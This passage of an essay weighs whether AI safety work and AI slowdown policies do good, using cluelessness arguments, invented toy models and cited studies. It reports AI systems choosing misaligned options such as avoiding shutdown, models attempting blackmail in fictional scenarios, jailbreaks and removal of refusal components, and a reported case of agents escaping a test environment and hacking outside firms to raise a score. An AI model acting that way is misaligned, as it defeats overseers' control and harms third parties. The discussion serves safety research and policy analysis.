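|---|---|---|
| Gain of 1 | +0.05 | −1.9 |
| Gain of 10 | +0.95 | −1.0 |

The intervention is ten times as likely to help as to harm, and everyone agrees on how the possible futures rank from best to worst, but it is still unclear whether the intervention is good or bad on balance. Knowing the exact probabilities would not settle this either.

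The donor doesn't need precise values, though, because the intervention does good whenever the loss is less than ten times the gain. But a limit on that ratio may be hard to defend, since the gain and the loss both depend on how good the rogue future is. Suppose the three futures are worth 10, 4 and −30. The gain is 6 and the loss 34, for a total of +0.26. If the rogue future is worth 8 instead, the gain falls to 2, the loss rises to 38, and the total is −0.18.

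### Extrapolating from known considerations

The simplest strategy proposed for doing good despite unawareness is to assume that unknown considerations cancel out, because they are as likely to favour an action as to count against it. DiGiovanni objects that discovering a new consideration should change our view of the ones still unknown, which breaks the symmetry.

That objection isn't enough by itself. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls, and every proportion is equally likely. The probability that the first ball drawn is red is one half. If it is red and goes back into the urn, the probability that the next is red rises to two thirds, but this doesn't show that one half was wrong before. DiGiovanni's stronger point is that we have already drawn many balls (the considerations we know of) by a process that may favour one colour.

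A commenter posting on behalf of the AI model Claude raised a similar problem in the AMA, using an urn of coins in which every coin biased towards one side has a counterpart equally biased towards the other. You don't know the bias of the coin you draw, but the philosopher James Joyce would give each side a probability of exactly one half. The commenter asked why unknown considerations should be different. DiGiovanni replied that we can have general reasons to think the unknown considerations are lopsided without knowing any of them. The commenter then asked whether those reasons also limit how lopsided they could be. This seems the right question, since a large enough known benefit could outweigh the unknown considerations if their lopsidedness is limited.

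Extrapolating from known considerations assumes that the unknown ones resemble them. Suppose a donor knows ten equally important considerations, and seven favour an action. If the ten are a fair sample, most of the unknown ones probably favour it too. But if favourable considerations are three times as easy to notice as unfavourable ones, the sample suggests a true ratio of favourable to unfavourable of 7/3 to 3, so only about 44 per cent are favourable. If unfavourable ones are three times as easy to notice instead, the figure is about 88 per cent.

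DiGiovanni lists biases in both directions. People who like to act may think of reasons to act, and people who dislike risk may think of dangers. What we read and whom we talk to also affect what occurs to us. He argues that we aren't justified in assuming the overall bias is zero just because we don't know its direction.

The best reply is that the donor may not need to assume that favourable and unfavourable considerations are equally easy to notice. In the example, the majority stays favourable unless favourable considerations are more than about 2.3 times as easy to notice as unfavourable ones. The donor could ask people who dislike the action to look for objections and see how many new ones they find. This test is useful, but it doesn't measure drawbacks that every searcher would miss.

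### Copying what worked in the past

In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, Tomasik (2013) recommends actions that seem likely to have good effects in many scenarios, such as encouraging philosophical inquiry and institutions that benefit everyone involved. Like DiGiovanni, he doesn't think unknown considerations simply cancel out (*A summary of Tomasik's Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*).

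Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who couldn't have foreseen the twentieth century but might have guessed that peace, reflection, good institutions and wisdom were important. Promoting them may have been close to the best thing the altruist could do, which suggests that it may still be close to the best thing to do now.

DiGiovanni agrees that this is some evidence. But the main influences on human welfare between 1800 and today were social and economic forces acting on human biology, and other forces may dominate the far future. How good the record looks also depends on what we count. Modern philosophy looks good if the aim is for people to live well, but disastrous if the aim is to save their immortal souls. The record also looks worse if animals count, because civilisation has brought factory farming.

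Weak evidence settles a choice when the other considerations exactly balance, but it may not when their balance is unclear. Suppose a good track record adds 0.5 to the expected value of the bed nets on every assignment. Its range was −11 to 13 and becomes −10.5 to 13.5. That still includes zero, so under maximality the evidence doesn't change which options are permissible.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo offers a better defence of trusting what has worked. A person a thousand years ago could reasonably trust their disgust at certain foods without knowing about evolution. Ngo thinks we can similarly trust cooperative instincts, such as honesty, to help humanity avoid pointless conflict. DiGiovanni answers that instincts about food have had feedback, because people who ate the wrong things became ill, but our instincts have had no comparable feedback about their effects on the far future.

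Ngo replied that people also have to make choices without precedent in their own lives, such as whether to emigrate to America in the 1700s. He also thought movements can learn from their mistakes, and that what they learn may matter more than the early damage. DiGiovanni wanted a reason to think the learning would outweigh the damage, and wasn't sure that emigrants who cared about the distant results had good grounds for their choices either.

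Ngo then asked whether we would still be clueless about founding movements if we understood society as well as twentieth-century economists understood the economy. DiGiovanni thought so, because founding a movement that improves the far future is unlike the cases such a theory would cover. When West pressed him in the AMA, he said the main problem is that nobody has developed a good enough theory, though he was open to the possibility that no theory could be good enough. He didn't think we would need to observe the far future to confirm such a theory, and he allowed that sufficiently advanced AI might help. So on his view, cluelessness may be temporary. This makes Ngo's appeal to learning more plausible in the long term, but it doesn't help a donor decide what to fund now.

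### Trusting simple arguments

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, argues in *Beware brittle arguments* (2013) that complicated arguments deserve less trust. An argument that economic progress is harmful may fail if any one of several uncertain claims is false, while the general case for progress doesn't depend on a detailed picture of the future. Christiano therefore thinks arguments against progress are usually too weak to outweigh its broad benefits.

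DiGiovanni agrees that a simple effect is more likely than any particular complicated one, but complicated effects are more numerous. Suppose each extra step halves the chance of an effect, and every effect can lead to three others of the same size. The three two-step effects together have 1.5 times the weight of the original effect, and the nine three-step effects have 2.25 times. The simple effect decides whether the overall effect is good or bad only if the others mostly cancel or their total weight is small, and DiGiovanni sees no good reason to assume either.

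Christiano's best answer may be that we have already observed many of the complicated effects. When people say that economic growth has improved lives, they are judging the overall result, including accidents, pollution and everything else. This is a real advantage over listing effects one by one, but it makes the argument from simplicity depend on the historical record, and therefore on whether the far future will resemble the past.

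### Aiming at near-term lock-in

Some events, such as human extinction or the permanent rule of a particular group or AI system, may soon fix the course of civilisation for a very long time. These events are near enough to study and their effects last, so a donor who changes how likely they are doesn't have to predict everything that follows. DiGiovanni considers this strategy one of the strongest in theory.

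He replies that it fails on both kinds of robustness. "Humans keep control" describes both wonderful and terrible futures, so its value is unclear. An attempt to prevent one kind of lock-in may also make another more likely, as in the toy case.

Greaves and William MacAskill are more confident. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves only one life per $100,000. DiGiovanni thinks this greatly understates how such work could backfire.

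Another answer is that later generations can fix our mistakes if humanity survives, but nobody can if it dies out. This is a good reason to keep options open, but survival under a permanent tyranny wouldn't keep them open. The argument therefore favours preventing any future from becoming permanent too soon, and the donor still has to know which actions would prevent that.

### Building capacity

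Donors who can't find a good action today can try to put better-informed people in a position to find one later. DiGiovanni distinguishes two ways of doing this. One is to build movements, spread values or gain influence, which changes a lot in the world. The other is to save money, make a few well-chosen connections or do research and share it selectively, which changes much less.

He objects to the first version because the long-run influence of a set of values depends on many things, such as access to advanced AI, sway over governments and willingness to bargain, and increasing one may reduce another. If a country wins a race to build powerful AI, its values may spread, but the race may also make a disaster more likely.

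Even cautious choices, such as saving money or looking for robust projects, can go wrong. Other people might copy a donor who saves and miss an opportunity that won't come again. Someone who spends their free time looking for robust projects may attempt one that does more harm than what they would otherwise have done.

DiGiovanni also argues that searching for a robustly good action may not be worthwhile even if the search succeeds. In the running example, suppose a donor will choose A without research and C with it. C beats doing nothing on all four models, but if M1 is right, it yields 2 units instead of the 48 from A. Maximality therefore gives no reason to do the research.

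Magnus Vinding defends capacity-building in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026). He argues that discoveries that reverse the case for an action are mostly a risk to projects that depend on one account of how the world works. They are much less of a risk to money and skilled people, which can be put to another use. He adds that unawareness is itself a reason to favour flexible resources, since much of their value lies in letting people act on considerations nobody has thought of yet.

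Our future selves may not share our aims, but he answers that their aims only have to be similar enough to ours. In studies that follow people over time, core values are fairly stable in adulthood, and concern for others tends to grow with age. A reader added that projects can also become much cheaper if we wait, as some software has because of AI, although people who need help now may not be able to wait.

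DiGiovanni replied in the comments that Vinding had answered particular worries but not the main one, which was that capacity-building probably has large side effects, including effects on lock-in, that we understand only coarsely and that could outweigh the benefits. Vinding agreed that the side effects could be large but denied that this rules out a weaker preference.

Vinding has the stronger argument in this exchange on research and savings, if the donor can still change course when new information arrives. His point about flexibility gives a reason to expect benefits without guessing what the unknown considerations are. But it doesn't measure the side effects, so it won't persuade someone who requires every admissible probability assignment to agree.

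### The essay competition

The EA Forum's competition in August 2026 attracted 76 essays, none of which was a decisive critique. According to Aldred and Tremlett, the judges saw promise in the winning essays but hadn't significantly changed their minds. They didn't award the prize of up to $50,000, which remains open.

This is only modest evidence that the argument is sound. Entrants had about two months, and DiGiovanni was judging attacks on his own work alongside Mogensen and Clifton, who had defended related views. Still, so many critics would probably have found any simple mistake in the argument.

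*Bottom-up bracketing*, written under the name Impartial Partially, shared second place with Vinding's essay. It defends a way to set unknown effects aside. The donor asks which action is better for each person and ignores everyone for whom the answer is unclear. If a net clearly helps one child and the donor can't tell how it affects anyone else, the donor should provide the net. This requires only that the unknown effects give no reason either way, not that they cancel out.

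DiGiovanni objected to an earlier version of this idea because people can divide up effects in different ways. A donor could set aside everything except the child's survival, or everything except one possible future in which the nets lead to extinction. The essay answers that people are the natural units, because they are the ones whose lives go well or badly. This argument moved DiGiovanni towards the view, though he thought moments in a person's life might be even better units. Mogensen wondered whether the verdict would depend on how we identify the same person across different outcomes.

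Even if this approach is right, it may not settle whether to give bed nets. As DiGiovanni points out, the nets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and those people have claims too. The donor can ignore them only if it is unclear how the nets affect each of them. If the nets clearly help some and harm others, the donor must again weigh two groups whose sizes nobody knows.

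## Technical AI safety work under the test

People in the field already know of several ways AI safety work could do harm, so a donor can doubt whether it does good without imagining unknown considerations. Technical safety work studies or changes AI systems themselves, rather than regulating the companies that build them. The baseline is that nobody does the extra safety work and the AI company keeps building its systems.

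The sign of the work may differ on five models:

- **Misalignment:** the main danger is AI with goals its designers didn't intend.
- **Misuse:** the main danger is people using obedient AI to do harm.
- **Acceleration:** safety work mainly helps companies build more capable systems sooner, or sell them.
- **Suffering:** partly successful alignment could lead to more suffering than complete failure.
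- **AI welfare:** AI systems can be harmed or benefited, and their welfare matters greatly.

More than one of these claims can be true at once. The acceleration claim differs from the others because it is about the work itself, so it counts against nearly any safety project. The useful evidence is about how far the claim is true.

### Alignment training

An AI system is aligned, in the narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Training systems to be aligned is clearly useful on the misalignment model, because an AI with the wrong goals might seek power, which helps with almost any goal.

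Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small language models on different mixtures of text, then gave them scenarios with one aligned choice and one misaligned choice that offered something tempting, such as more resources or protection from shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45 per cent of the time. When the researchers added about 1 per cent of text describing AIs that behave well in difficult situations, the rate fell to 9 per cent. After both models received the same further training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34 and 9 per cent. This is encouraging, but the test used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from long tasks such as running a company's computers for a month.

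Technical AI safety work does less well under the misuse model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without alignment, because alignment makes an AI predictable and useful to the person giving orders. Companies train systems to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and a little further training can remove them. The designers, or a government that controls them, can use the same methods to give a system harmful goals.

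Some kinds of alignment training add more to this risk than others. A system that follows whatever instructions it currently has is easier to misuse, while one with a fixed set of goals is more dangerous if the goals are wrong. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about robustness research, which in AI means keeping a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs. That work could block some misuse without making the system more obedient, though it could also make badly chosen goals harder to correct.

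Progress on one kind of alignment may set back another. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) leaves it to future experiments to determine how often methods that stop a model from inventing facts also improve abilities it would need to scheme against its developers.

### Whether safety methods raise capability

The acceleration model has a well-known precedent in training on human feedback, which researchers developed partly as a safety method and which then helped turn text predictors into products such as ChatGPT. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that two common measures of alignment with human preferences had correlations of 62 and 79 per cent with general capability. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, correlated negatively with capability.

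Many researchers have worried about the opposite effect, a "safety tax" in which safety training makes a model worse at other things. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) even defines the tax as inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss, and recent measurements support that advice:

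| Work | Effect of the safety method on other abilities |
|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | A loss of at most 4 percentage points, averaged over seven tests |
| *Safety Instincts* (2025) | Performance in mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed the same or improved |
| *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) | Reasoning accuracy 21 to 30 per cent higher than with ordinary safety training |
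| *ReSI* (2026) | Changes of −0.9 to +2.3 points on a knowledge and reasoning test for three models, and a larger loss for a fourth |

The third result shows a smaller loss of reasoning ability from safety training, but no improvement over the model's ability before that training. Together, these studies give little evidence that current alignment methods make models much more capable.

The *ReSI* results are weaker evidence about sales. *ReSI* also measured how often models comply with harmless requests. Compliance rose from about 96 per cent to between 98 and 99 per cent in two models and fell by 2.8 percentage points in the other two. Companies can more easily sell a model that refuses dangerous requests but not ordinary ones, and they are also more willing to use a method that produces one. Their willingness to use it is good if the misalignment model is right and bad if the acceleration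 model is right.

Faster AI development could leave safety researchers less time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if companies replace their systems twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety research. Suppose a project lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points but raises it by 1 point for every year it brings powerful AI forward. The project lowers the chance overall if it brings powerful AI forward by less than two years. None of the studies in the table estimates the speed-up in years. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which uses minimax regret to decide how to divide computing power, includes a case in which extra safety research speeds up capability, but it assumes the size of this effect rather than estimating it.

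As a safeguard, *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes funding safety projects only if their measured correlation with capability, calculated by Ren and colleagues' method, stays below a limit.

That correlation varies widely with the test and the models. On *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, more capable models were generally safer. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues found that models with more knowledge were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 across 21 models but only −0.16 across 40.

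A correlation across models also doesn't show how a safety method affects any one model. Larger models might score better on a safety test for many reasons, and a method that improves one model's score might leave its other abilities unchanged. Funders would learn more from before-and-after comparisons like those in the table.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study how an AI system's internal computations produce its behaviour. On the misalignment model, they might find a goal that the system's answers don't reveal. On the AI welfare model, they might help show whether a system has the internal processes needed for pleasure or pain, if anyone can work out what those processes are.

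The most credible route to harm is that people can use the same knowledge to change a model. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that researchers have located components associated with refusing requests in particular model families. Someone who knows where such a component is may be able to disable it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that such methods require access to a model's internals, so a closed model's designers can use them but its ordinary users can't. Anyone who downloads an open-weights model can also use them.

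Interpretability could also make AI easier to sell, because businesses prefer systems they can understand. A contributor to *The AI people have been right a lot*, an online discussion, suggests that companies would therefore have had reason to do this work anyway. If so, an extra grant for it does both less good and less harm.

There is little direct evidence about how interpretability affects capability. The proposal for a fund with a correlation limit calls interpretability dual-use, meaning it can serve both safety and capability. But Ren and colleagues, whose method the fund would use, left out transparency research because it had no well-established benchmarks. Funders therefore can't take a score for interpretability from the study's results, and would first need to agree on what counts as success.

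### Evaluations of dangerous capabilities

Evaluators test whether an AI system could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. If the test shows a danger, the company can add safeguards or delay release. Testing could do good on both the misalignment and misuse models, but only if the company acts on the results. *Against racing to AGI* argues that evaluations are much less useful when competition prevents anyone from holding back.

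Tests for misuse risk should measure uplift, the advantage a determined user gains from the model over what search engines, public documents and ordinary software already provide. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reports that leading AI companies have acknowledged the importance of uplift, but that experiments measuring it are scarce. Without such experiments, a company may know that its model can answer difficult questions about viruses but not whether the answers help anyone do harm.

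Evaluations can do harm by giving false reassurance. Wang and colleagues examined a benchmark that asks models to judge whether records of an AI agent's behaviour are unsafe. A model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models tested. They also found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, that disappeared when 18 models were compared. A company that chose a model using that main measure or the apparent trade-off could easily be misled.

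Evaluators may also have to build the tools they worry about. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks and found that 57 per cent acknowledged possible misuse, but only 15 per cent reported countermeasures. An evaluator who publishes a working attack takes a similar risk, though not all of these papers are evaluations for AI companies. This kind of harm seems easier to prevent than the kinds alignment training could cause, because evaluators can give the company the details and publish only the conclusion.

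### Recruiting and training researchers

Training programmes can have a larger effect than a single project because their graduates may work for decades. MATS, one of the largest in AI safety, gives researchers 12 weeks of mentoring and a stipend. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 people have taken part since late 2021, and 75 per cent of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Their employers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and many smaller safety organisations. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gave earlier figures of 446 participants and about 80 per cent.

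The obvious danger is that people trained for safety go on to make AI more capable. *MATS alumni impact analysis* reports a survey of people who finished before the winter of 2023–24, three of whom said they worked on capabilities. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the main training of new models. Another described their job as "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and the third was at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve AI safety. This suggests that few early graduates had openly moved into capabilities work.

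Later data are harder to interpret. MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, mostly from people who had stayed in touch or done well. Among the 18 respondents in the latest cohort, 94 per cent were recorded as working at an AI safety organisation and 100 per cent at a frontier lab. The two categories must overlap, so the figures don't show how many people work on making AI safer and how many on making it more capable. Respondents most often credited the programme with improving their research skills and strengthening their résumés, both of which would also help them get a job improving AI capabilities.

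The effect also depends on what the graduates would have done otherwise. Suppose 25 out of 100 graduates end up working on capabilities. If 40 of the 100 would have done so without the programme, it has reduced the number by 15. If only 5 would have, it has increased the number by 20. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. That is good evidence that MATS made a difference in one case, but MATS chose the testimonial for its website.

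Even graduates who stay in safety can produce research with mixed effects. In August 2026, MATS fellows and their colleagues described a way to make AI companies' weaker models reveal the hidden reasoning of stronger ones. They reported the flaw to the companies and proposed fixes, but until those fixes were in place, the method could have helped competitors copy the stronger models.

### Early warnings about AI risk

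People who warned about AI in the 2000s and 2010s hoped to make its development safer, but critics say they helped start the race to build it. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) describes some of those warning of extinction as among the industry's biggest champions. Open Philanthropy gave millions of dollars to OpenAI in its early years, and many of OpenAI's safety researchers later left for Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* says that outsiders also took over the movement's terms "AI safety" and "AI alignment".

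Anthony DiGiovanni cites this advocacy as something that once seemed robustly good and later looked doubtful. Ben West disagreed in Tremlett and DiGiovanni's question-and-answer session, guessing that most of the people involved had thought harm quite possible. In West's view, the advocates misjudged a risk they knew about. In 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had named "attention hazard", the danger of drawing attention to a harmful possibility. At a conference in 2015, someone told West that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI-risk organisation, was doing more harm than good because of this hazard.

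DiGiovanni replied that most early advocates still considered their work robustly good in his sense. Both accounts could be true, since a person can expect a project to do good overall while knowing that it might backfire. West's examples show that this is a poor example of an unforeseen consideration, but also that naming a risk in advance doesn't ensure that people weigh it correctly.

The contributor who thought companies would have studied interpretability anyway also thought AI might have developed much the same without the safety movement. If so, the movement would bear less responsibility for the AI race and deserve less credit for any safety research. If both shrank by the same proportion, whether its net effect was good or bad would not change.

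Tice and colleagues tested another way warnings might backfire, through the text used to train models. When they removed most discussion of AI from that text, misaligned choices fell from 45 to 31 per cent. Adding stories and articles about misaligned AI raised the rate to 51 per cent on scenarios like those in the added text, but had no effect on other scenarios. After further training, the model trained on the extra stories and articles behaved better than the ordinary one. These results give little reason to stop writing about AI risk, especially since adding examples of good behaviour worked much better than removing bad ones.

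### Partial success and the welfare of AI

Some people who give priority to preventing suffering worry about alignment that nearly works. An almost aligned AI might keep vast numbers of people or other conscious beings alive and treat them badly, whereas an AI that cares nothing for people might kill everyone and fill its territory with machines that feel nothing.

This could happen through a sign error in an AI's goal, among other ways. In 2019, a coding error at OpenAI reversed the reward while researchers were training GPT-2 on human feedback, and the model learned to write the kind of text its raters had marked lowest. A powerful AI with a detailed but reversed model of human values could do far more harm than one that had never learned them. A hostile AI could also threaten the people an aligned AI cares about in order to extract concessions from it.

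The effect of a research project may then depend on how far the field has got. Suppose failure is worth 0, partial success −30 and full success +20, with the following invented probabilities:

| State of alignment research | Failure | Partial success | Full success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 5% | 15% | +1.5 |
| Middle | 50% | 30% | 20% | −5 |
| Late | 20% | 10% | 70% | +11 |

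Moving from the early to the middle stage does harm, but moving from the middle to the late stage does a lot of good. A donor who pays for the first step therefore needs some confidence that others will pay for the second. The objection is weaker if researchers can directly reduce the worst kinds of partial success, for example by checking for reversed goals. Nobody has evidence for probabilities like these, so it remains unclear whether the work is good or bad overall on this model.

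Even if AI were fully aligned with human wishes, some people would still doubt that safety work is good in the long run. People slaughter an estimated 100 billion animals a year, mostly from factory farms, and if humanity survives, it might take that practice to other planets.

The AI welfare model raises a different problem, because alignment training might harm the systems it changes. In one of Tice and colleagues' scenarios, an AI is designing its successor, and the aligned choice is to follow the developers' specification even though the AI's own preferences may then disappear. This is simply good behaviour if AIs have no welfare, but if they do, alignment training could be good or bad for them, depending partly on whether it leaves them content or only stops them from objecting. DiGiovanni notes how hard it is to tell whether a system has the functions needed for good or bad experiences,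 and asks whether people would still want to control AIs so heavily if they saw them as persons.

### Whether planning must beat not planning

In a forum exchange, a defender of safety research argued that it is too pessimistic to conclude, from the many ways the research could do harm, that nobody can tell whether it helps. The defender imagined two equally skilled teams about to play an unfamiliar board game. One spends an hour studying the rules and planning, while the other throws the rulebook away and watches television. Most people would bet on the first team, even though neither has had any feedback and the first team's plans may turn out to be bad. Similarly, the defender argued, it must be better for someone to think about what happens if a cosmic ray or a programming mistake reverses an AI's goal than for nobody to do so.

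A critic replied that private thinking is mostly harmless but not necessarily good in expectation, and that publishing has further effects. A paper might draw attention away from more important risks, or improve cooperation between people with different priorities. The critic had found it useful to learn about reversed goals, but this had also made them less sure about nearly every other project. They preferred to look for portfolios in which one project's benefits offset another's risks.

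The defender then suggested that they were talking about two kinds of research. Some work does good on some plausible views and harm on none, so researchers should simply publish it. Other work does good on some views and harm on others, so researchers should examine it case by case. The defender thought most technical work was of the first kind, while the critic thought almost none of it was. The critic quoted Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who had found AI-related projects nearly as likely to do harm as good whenever he investigated them. The defender answered that Muehlhauser mostly worked on governance, where mixed effects are more common.

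The board game is a good reply to someone who thinks planning is useless without feedback. But the players agree on what winning means and one team's planning doesn't help the other, whereas published safety research is also available to people who want to build AI faster or misuse it. The defender's later point is more useful, because research that helps on some models and does no harm on the rest is better than the baseline under almost any rule. Work on preventing reversed goals may come close to this standard, but general alignment training doesn't.

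### The signs compared

The table below gives the author's reading of the evidence. The baseline for comparison is that the work isn't done and the company continues. "Unclear" means there are credible routes to both good and harm, with no good way to weigh them.

None of the four actions is good on all five models, so maximality doesn't rule out the baseline. Combining them doesn't help, because all four are bad on the acceleration model. A donor who counts the models on which each action is good would favour interpretability and evaluations, but the table doesn't show how large the effects are. Someone who thinks misalignment is by far the largest danger, and that recent methods add little to capability, could reasonably put alignment training first.

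| Action | Misalignment | Misuse | Acceleration | Suffering | AI welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Good | Unclear | Bad, mainly by making AI easier to sell | Unclear | Unclear |
| Interpretability | Good | Unclear | Bad, but largely unmeasured | Unclear | Good, if it helps identify welfare |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | Good, if the company responds | Good, if the company responds | Slightly bad, through false reassurance | Unclear | Unclear |
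| Recruiting and training researchers | Good | Unclear | Bad, if it adds to capabilities staff | Unclear | Unclear |

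## Slowing, regulating and monitoring AI development under the test

A policy that slows AI companies down avoids the objection that safety work speeds them up, but it can let someone less careful take the lead. Laws on testing, reporting and security can have the same drawback to a lesser degree.

These policies became practical questions in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,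 OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks governments to prepare for a slowdown rather than begin one.

The sign of each policy depends on what would happen without it:

| Policy | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Slowdown or pause | Leading companies train more capable models as soon as they can |
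| Mandatory outside testing | Companies test their own models and invite outsiders when they choose |
| Incident reporting with protection for whistleblowers | Companies disclose what current law requires, and anything else they choose |
| Securing models against theft | Each company sets its own standard |

The baseline already includes some law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the European Union's AI Act. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation had largely stalled in Congress by late November.

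### What a slowdown depends on

A slowdown is useful only if people do something with the time. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying the dangers of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what can go wrong, so an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a pause that could do good now could have done harm in 2023.

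*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes a legal speed limit. Under that limit, as described in *AI* (Parekh 2026), a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. This is decent evidence that a company will put effort into safety during a delay, but it's too early to tell whether the effort makes models safer.

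The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a two-week wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei's offer is like slowing to 85. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI reaches the level he fears after six more generations of models. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 84 days in total. Waiting 60 to 90 days each time would add 12 to 18 months, which is a serious delay but also long enough for rivals to catch up.

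Estimates of how far behind those rivals are differ considerably. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares the best public models with open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

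All of these comparisons may understate the leaders' advantage, because companies may have stronger models that they haven't released. A lag also doesn't show how fast rivals would advance if the leaders stopped. Some rivals may rely on distillation, training a model on another model's answers. Willison (2026) quotes a call for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". If distillation is important to rivals' progress, a pause by the leaders would slow them too.

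Unused computing power could cancel part of the gain. If companies keep building data centres during a pause, they can start a much larger training run on the day it ends, and progress may then come in a sudden jump. Recent pauses were too short to show what would happen after a pause of a year. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August, as Fortune (2026) reported. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. As a result of these pauses, OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

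A slowdown also gives power to whoever doesn't join it. Amodei opposes a full stop mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, so he wants to combine pacing with limits on chip exports to China. Saunders (2026) recounts in *AIPolitics 29* that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, gave a similar warning about China when he opposed a moratorium.

Delay can also do harm more directly, by postponing cures. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Someone who shares this expectation but thinks AI's dangers are small should oppose even a short delay.

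### A six-month delay in 363 futures

Robust Decision Making (RDM), which tests a plan against many futures to find out where it fails, can show how these assumptions work together. The following exercise is invented. Suppose the leading American companies stop training more capable models for six months while their rivals carry on. Three inputs are uncertain:

- L is the rivals' lag, from 2 to 12 months in whole months.
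- u is the share of the time won that companies use well, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10.
- h is the share of the benefit they lose when they restart with unused computing power: 0, 25 or 50 per cent.

The combinations make 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 futures. One unit of value is the good done by one well-used month. Each month with a less careful rival in the lead costs 1 unit, and each month of delay costs 0.2 units in lost benefits such as new medicines. The value of the slowdown is then

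V = u(1 − h) × min(6, L) − max(0, 6 − L) − 0.2 × 6.

The first term stops growing after L months because by then a rival has caught up. The sign depends on L and on u(1 − h), the share of the possible benefit that companies actually get:

| Rivals' lag | Share of the possible benefit needed for the slowdown to do good |
|---|---|
| 3 months or less | Impossible |
| 4 months | More than 80% |
| 5 months | More than 44% |
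| 6 months or more | More than 20% |

Even if companies get the whole benefit, the slowdown does harm when the lag is below 3.6 months. Among the published estimates, Raschka's 93 days is below that threshold, so the slowdown does harm whatever share of the benefit companies get. At Mozilla's 4.4 months, it does good if companies get more than about 64 per cent of the benefit, and at Barry's six to seven months, 20 per cent is enough.

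The six-month delay does good in 169 of the 363 futures. Of the 194 in which it doesn't, 117 have a lag of less than six months. That suggests either shortening the delay or ending it as soon as a rival catches up.

| Plan | Futures in which it does good | Worst result | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months, whatever happens | 169 (47%) | −5.2 | +4.8 |
| Two months | 242 (67%) | −0.4 | +1.6 |
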